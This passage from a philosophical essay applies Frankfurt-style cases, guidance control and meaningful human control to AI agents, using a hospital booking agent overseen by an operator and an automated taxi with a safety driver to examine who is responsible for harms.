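In *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (2012), Fischer assumes determinism in his example, but doesn't assume that determinism alone removes alternatives. Jones raises his left eyebrow before deciding to vote for a Democrat and his right before deciding to vote for a Republican. Black, who is ready to intervene, sees the left eyebrow go up and does nothing. Fischer claims that Black's readiness and determinism together make it impossible for Jones to choose otherwise, but that Black's readiness doesn't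 explain Jones's vote.

Randolph Clarke objects that under determinism, the same processes that bring about the action also make it unavoidable, whereas Black makes it unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Fischer grants this difference but replies that a factor which removes alternatives undermines responsibility only if it belongs to the right sort of explanation, as hypnosis does. He leaves open whether determinism is such a factor. He concludes only that if determinism rules out responsibility, it doesn't do so by removing alternatives.

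Other philosophers try to do without a sign that determines the decision. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers an example that requires no prediction and is designed to escape Widerker's and Kane's objections. In a hospital version, a hidden process inside the model would be certain to produce, at noon, a decision to keep the patient waiting, unless the agent's own deliberation produced the same decision at that moment.

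In the "buffer" cases of David Hunt and Derk Pereboom, the agent must take an earlier step before it can decide otherwise, but the step doesn't commit it to deciding otherwise. Suppose the agent can't consider moving a patient until it has opened an exceptions form, and that it sometimes opens the form but still keeps the patient waiting. Ruth's program would take over as soon as the form opened, but today the agent never opens it. The agent could have opened the form, but that isn't the same as moving the patient, and it had no reason to think that opening the form would by itself spare it blame.

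### Running a copy first

Software gives Ruth a better source of information than a twitch. She can run a copy of the agent with the same file, weights, instructions and random seed. If the copy keeps the patient waiting, she leaves the original alone. If the copy moves her, Ruth prepares to intervene. (The copy also has to reproduce the original's rounding.)

This deals with the flicker, because Ruth doesn't need any sign from the original. But it makes the other problem worse, since the copy is a reliable guide only if the inputs determine the output. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma* discusses a driverless taxi that injures a pedestrian, and quotes the thought that "it seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice". Someone who agrees will think the agent already had no choice before Ruth made her copy, so adding Ruth won't change their mind. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle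 of Alternate Possibilities* defends this resistance from a compatibilist standpoint, arguing that people who begin with the common-sense view that responsibility requires alternatives should not give it up because of Frankfurt's stories.

Still, the copy lets the engineers run the agent with Ruth standing by and again without her, and confirm that every step of the calculation is the same. If the agent lacks responsibility, Ruth's idle presence is not the reason. An idle override therefore doesn't undermine guidance control, but this doesn't settle whether a deterministic machine can be responsible.

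If the hospital takes its random numbers from radioactive decay, the copy can only give Ruth the odds. She could instead read each number after the machine draws it and before the agent uses it. The distant past would not determine the decision, but the number would once drawn. Kane could object that the randomness has to occur in the choice itself, not a moment earlier.

Fischer adds a coin toss to the original story. If the coin lands heads, Black leaves Jones alone, and if it lands tails, Black makes him vote the other way. In the actual case it lands heads. If the case were replayed many times, as in van Inwagen's thought experiment, Jones would vote differently about half the time. But his actual deliberation is the same as it would be without the coin, so Fischer concludes that the mere possibility of such replays doesn't remove control. The argument is persuasive for Black's coin,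 which stays outside Jones's deliberation, but it is weaker when applied to a language model's random draws, because they are part of how the model reaches its decision.

### The swimmer and the sharks

Fischer and Ravizza's example of the sharks shows that an obstacle can sometimes affect responsibility even when it plays no part in the agent's decision. John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes he could easily save her. He can't be bothered and walks on, and the child drowns. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. Without the sharks, John would be responsible for failing to save her, but Fischer thinks he isn't responsible for this, given that they were there.

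Fischer distinguishes whether someone is responsible from what he is responsible for. John is responsible for deciding not to try to save the child, but not for failing to save her, because he couldn't have saved her.

The sharks give John some excuse, but the driving instructor gave Sally none for soaking a pedestrian. One plausible explanation is that the child was already drowning, whereas nothing was going to soak the pedestrian until Sally set out to do it. Sartorio has a similar case without an omission. A man who wants someone dead diverts a runaway train onto a side track that soon rejoins the main line, and the train kills the victim. Sartorio thinks that if the main track was intact, so that the train would have killed the victim anyway, the man is responsible for his bad intention but not for the death. When harm is already on its way, an agent's responsibility for it seems to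 depend on whether the agent could have made a difference.

Suppose the agent leaves the hospital's patient, who is already ill, waiting and she loses her sight, but Ruth's program would have blocked any attempt to move her to an earlier appointment. If the agent can be responsible for anything, it is responsible for deciding to keep her waiting, but not for her failure to get an earlier appointment. An incident report that recorded only the outcome would omit this distinction, as well as the difference between this agent and one that tried to move her and was stopped.

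Ruth might offer a similar excuse, since she never blocked anything and the patient would have waited even without her program. But unlike the agent, she could have moved the patient herself.

### What the operator can control

Ruth may have the regulative control that the agent lacks. She can let its decision stand or change it, and she guides the result either way. But she has this control over a particular decision only if she notices it in time, understands what is wrong and has the authority to act.

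de la Torre Dwyer, in *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, argues that Frankfurt's examples treat Black as a simple machine that reacts in a fixed way to each signal, and that giving him real agency restores Jones's alternatives. Frankfurt allows for a machine in Black's place, so this doesn't refute him. It does matter for human oversight, because an operator who might be distracted or change her mind doesn't guarantee anything. The agent could have moved the patient on a morning when Ruth wasn't looking.

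Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

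A stop button is of little use to someone who can't keep up with the agent. If the agent makes 600 bookings an hour and Ruth needs 20 seconds to check each one, she can check only 180 of them. Holding every booking for five minutes would give her more time for each, but the queue would still grow. If she checked only the bookings where the agent had noted a danger, she would have less work, but she would miss the dangers the agent failed to recognise.

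Even with fewer decisions to watch, people may react too late. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Nobody was rushing the radiologists, and they could have rejected every wrong suggestion.

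Neither case involved a language model agent, and oversight of those may work better or worse. But both cases show that a person's formal power to override a system is little evidence of how much control they actually have. If Ruth approves a harmful booking after having six seconds to check it, it would be unfair to blame her as though she had chosen it, since the hospital managers gave her 600 bookings an hour and had plenty of time to do otherwise.

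## Guidance control shared between people and machines

Ruth can't check 600 bookings an hour, and the managers who set that pace never open a patient's file. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for guidance control in arrangements like this one, where people act through a machine that makes many decisions without them. They ask what would keep people in control of what the machine does, and so responsible for it, rather than whether the machine itself is responsible.

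The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners insist that people must control any decision to use lethal force. Someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control.

### From one agent to a system

Fischer and Ravizza look for the mechanism inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea that a mind can extend into the tools a person uses, and count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They then set two conditions:

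- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and also that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of what it does.

Tracking, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, replaces reasons-responsiveness. A detector tracks the presence of children near a target when it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. Whether a device tracks something can depend on the people using it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

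The machine no longer has to recognise anything as a reason, because people can do that part. Even a rule table could help to satisfy tracking if its authors chose the rules well. In another way, tracking asks for more than Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity. Nozick's test concerns what would happen if the facts changed, which usually means in the scenario most like the actual one, so it is closer to strong responsiveness. That standard was too strict for people, because of weakness of will, but nobody needs to make the same allowance for a car. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do allow for unreliable machines, and suggest setting a threshold for each purpose.)

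Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the ownership condition with a tracing condition. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility traces back to an earlier decision to drink. Their condition also covers decisions made by other people. If a collision-avoidance system leaves a pilot no way to avoid a crash, responsibility may trace back to the pilot's failure to check the system before take-off, or to designers who made it impossible to check.

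Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to have accepted that she is a fair target of others' reactions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand this. But they also write that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if commanders don't perceive its actions as their own, so they seem to want more than their definition requires.

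The larger change is that different people can now meet the two conditions. Sally meets both herself, since her reasoning responds to the child in the road and she owns that reasoning. In a system, the reasons may be a legislator's, while an engineer has the understanding. The system can then be under meaningful human control even though no single person has guidance control over what it does.

### A taxi with a safety driver

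Suppose a company tests an automated taxi on city streets at night. Owen sits behind the wheel and is supposed to brake if the software makes a mistake. The engineers simulate 100 scenes with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, and the taxi brakes in 98 of them. When the pedestrian crosses elsewhere, it brakes in 60 of 100. It hardly ever brakes when the road is empty. The reason not to hit a pedestrian is equally strong at a marked crossing and away from one, but the software responds to it reliably only at crossings.

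The system also includes Owen. If he would brake in 38 of the 40 scenes that the software misses, he and the software together handle 98. But the engineers have to assess Owen as he is during the shift. If he is tired after three hours and would catch only 10 of those 40, the total is 70, and how he performs when fresh is not evidence about the process now driving the taxi.

Tracing depends on what each person understands.

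| | Understands the taxi's limits | Understands that others may blame them |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Yes | No |
| Owen | No | Yes |
| Fleet manager | No | No |

The engineers know about the weakness away from crossings but think dealing with it is Owen's job. Owen knows people will blame him for a crash, but his training led him to think the taxi sees better than he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and a military commander, and conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

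To be "in a position to understand", Owen would need to know that the test results existed and be able to interpret them. The company could reply that having the results on its server was enough, but that would make the condition worthless, since almost anyone could then meet it without knowing anything. Briefing Owen would add a second "yes" to his row, but he would still have to stay alert on a road where almost nothing happens.

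Drivers' feelings of safety and trust are an imperfect guide to whether a car tracks their reasons. In interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that people tended to feel safer and to trust the car more when it tracked their reasons, but there were notable exceptions.

A system can also track a reason that nobody present can answer for. Suppose the taxi slows to a crawl on an empty street, and the passenger misses her train. The street has a school for deaf children, who might not hear the taxi coming, and lessons are about to end. During the holidays the taxi drives past at normal speed, so it is tracking a good moral reason. The city council asked for the rule and an engineer wrote it, but neither Owen nor the passenger has heard of it. This satisfies the tracking condition, because the reasons can come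 from anyone along the chain, including legislators. It also satisfies the tracing condition, as long as a suitable person exists somewhere. If the engineer has left and nobody else knows about the rule, tracing fails even though the taxi still protects the children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such systems to a manipulated person, who responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own.

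### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track, to be settled case by case. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks that researchers have also been unclear about what a reason is. A motivating reason is the agent's own belief and desire, such as believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because they expect rain has a motivating reason, but if the sky stays clear, they have no normative reason to carry it.

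Much of the work on tracking treats reasons as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because theories of reasons-responsiveness are about normative reasons. An addict acts on her desires every day but can't act on the good reasons to stop. If the taxi tracked the intentions of a passenger in a hurry, it might speed past a parked bus when, unknown to her, a child was about to step out from behind it.

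He seems right about this, but it changes the verdict on another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases. A commander knowingly sends a weapon that can't follow the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks her wicked reasons. If such control requires tracking normative reasons, the weapon isn't under it, since it doesn't respond to the strongest reasons against the attack. The commander is still obviously responsible. The simplest explanation is that she has ordinary guidance control over launching the weapon and uses it as a means, as she might use poison.

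Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns who is responsible. An agent-neutral reason applies to anyone in the same situation, whereas an agent-relative reason refers to a particular person, as when I should visit someone because she is my mother. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, no set of reasons belongs to the engineers rather than to Owen, and we can't work out whom to hold responsible from the reasons the taxi tracks. Non-utilitarians face this difficulty too, because the deaf children's safety is a reason for everybody.

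Veluwenkamp considers three possible responses. Defenders of tracking could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out some popular moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he prefers. This last response is sensible, but it gives up the attractive idea that people are responsible for a machine because it responds to their reasons. Testing whose judgement affects the machine's behaviour would not save that idea, because the test measures influence. The taxi would behave differently after the next update if the engineers changed their minds about a risk, but not if Owen changed his, and this would be true even if the engineers' judgement were terrible.

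### Setting reasons in advance

Reasons also differ in how far they are from the action. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, wants to get home, and hopes to be rested for work tomorrow. The first is a proximal reason, and the others are increasingly distal. A car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons, by yielding and merging when it should, and still fail to respond to its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

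In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that distal reasons become the main problem with AI agents that take many small steps. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she reviewed only the overall pattern, she could miss a breach of confidence. A human assistant would pick up her priorities from training and conversation, but she can't count on the agent to do the same. So before it starts, she should write down the rules and values it must follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the document.

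This would suit Ruth, who has time to write instructions but not to read every booking. Her document might require the agent to refer to her any case with a risk of permanent harm. But the document only sets out what the agent ought to track, and if the agent didn't follow it, Ruth would think she was in control when she wasn't. Baum and colleagues recognise this danger and distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection.

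### Control gaps

Suppose the taxi hits someone crossing away from a marked crossing. Many philosophers would say that this could create a responsibility gap, in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that such a gap is impossible:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
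3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The second premise is open to doubt. A man who has gambled away all his money still seems to have a reason to repay his debts. But their diagnosis of particular cases doesn't depend on that premise. They think people see responsibility gaps where there was only an accident, or where somebody is indirectly to blame. For example, the engineers were not at the crash, but they knew about the weakness and didn't tell Owen.

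Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to look for control gaps. They use "moral control" to mean responsiveness to moral reasons, a term chosen to stay neutral about the details of Fischer and Ravizza's account. A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The taxi had such a gap before it hit anyone. The people who build and regulate such machines have a duty to close the gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do so. They could turn the taxi into a moral agent, give a human operator meaningful control over it, or reduce the control it needs, either by adding physical safeguards such as a speed limiter or by restricting where it may drive.

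The distinction between adding control and needing less of it resolves a puzzle in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's earlier account. They suggest that separate lanes could keep a car under meaningful control even if it can't deal safely with pedestrians. The lanes would protect people, but they wouldn't make the car any better at responding to them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can say that the car needs less control in a separate lane, but this makes their standard one of acceptable risk. A taxi limited to walking pace might have no control gap and still respond to hardly any reasons, so closing the gap doesn't establish guidance control.

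They also write that a control gap in a machine must be due to a failure by the people who enabled it, and that these people are in principle to blame. This claim is too strong, because by their own account blameless ignorance is an excuse, and careful engineers can miss a flaw that nobody could have foreseen.

When several people contribute to a crash, Fischer and Ravizza's test for outcomes can also imply that no one is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake by acting differently, so none seems to have controlled the outcome. Three teams at the taxi company could be in the same position if each left a flaw and any two flaws were enough to cause the crash. Van de Poel and Sand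 consider a weaker test, which asks whether there is at least one scenario in which the person's action makes a difference. All three teams meet this test, because each flaw would have made the difference if only one of the others had been present. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the test may be too weak.

### Accepting responsibility for a machine

In 2015 the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander should accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame requires fault. Saying "blame me" doesn't make blame appropriate if the commander did nothing wrong, and it's unnecessary if she did, because she was already open to blame.

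Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that there are responsibility gaps, but thinks people can make themselves answerable instead. Someone who is answerable owes the victims an explanation, and may also owe them an apology, concern for how they are doing, and steps to prevent more harm. Kiener holds that a person can take on these duties by declaring that she does, even after the harm has happened.

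Kiener models the duty to answer for a machine's harm on promising. On David Owens's theory, we can bind ourselves by promises because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that people harmed by a machine similarly have an interest in being owed an answer, and in being able to insist on it or waive it. Otherwise, everyone might treat their injury like storm damage, which nobody has to answer for. But somebody must also take on the duty, because the injured person's interest alone doesn't create it, just as my neighbour's wish that I were obliged to paint his house doesn't oblige me to.

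The person who takes responsibility must have helped to develop or use the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the taxi would only insult the pedestrian. The person's answer is worth more the closer she was to the harm and the more she contributed to it. Owen was closest to the harm, but an engineer could explain more.

The obvious weakness is that nobody may volunteer. Kiener replies that taking responsibility can sometimes be a duty, and that employers could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is fairer than imposing blame in advance, because being asked to explain is a much lighter burden. Baum, Kiener and colleagues similarly hold that someone who deploys an AI agent is answerable for the harm it does even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. A company could still abuse the arrangement by making Owen answerable for software he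 has no means of understanding, so that he could apologise for the harm it does but not explain it.

Answerability requires less control than blame does. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who suddenly slaps you during a conversation. You may demand an explanation even if it turns out he had a seizure, because you had good reason to think he controlled his hand. They also think a person can reasonably take responsibility for preventing a future harm before she can prevent it, and then try to gain the control she needs. An engineer who answers for the crash might do this by insisting on access to the braking software.

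None of this gives the taxi the ownership it lacks. An agent must have ownership before it acts, whereas the engineer can make herself answerable with a single statement a week after the crash. Her statement doesn't change the taxi's view of itself, if it has one. It gives her duties to the victim, but it doesn't turn the taxi's past decisions into her actions or make her a fitting target of resentment.

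However, a person can come to own a mechanism that includes a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin and so can't blame the coin. Owen would be in much the same position if he had known how often the software missed pedestrians and had chosen to rely on it anyway while he read his messages. The decision to rely on the taxi would be his own and would come from reasoning that could have responded to the danger, so he would have guidance control over it. He could then be to blame for the crash as well as answerable for it.
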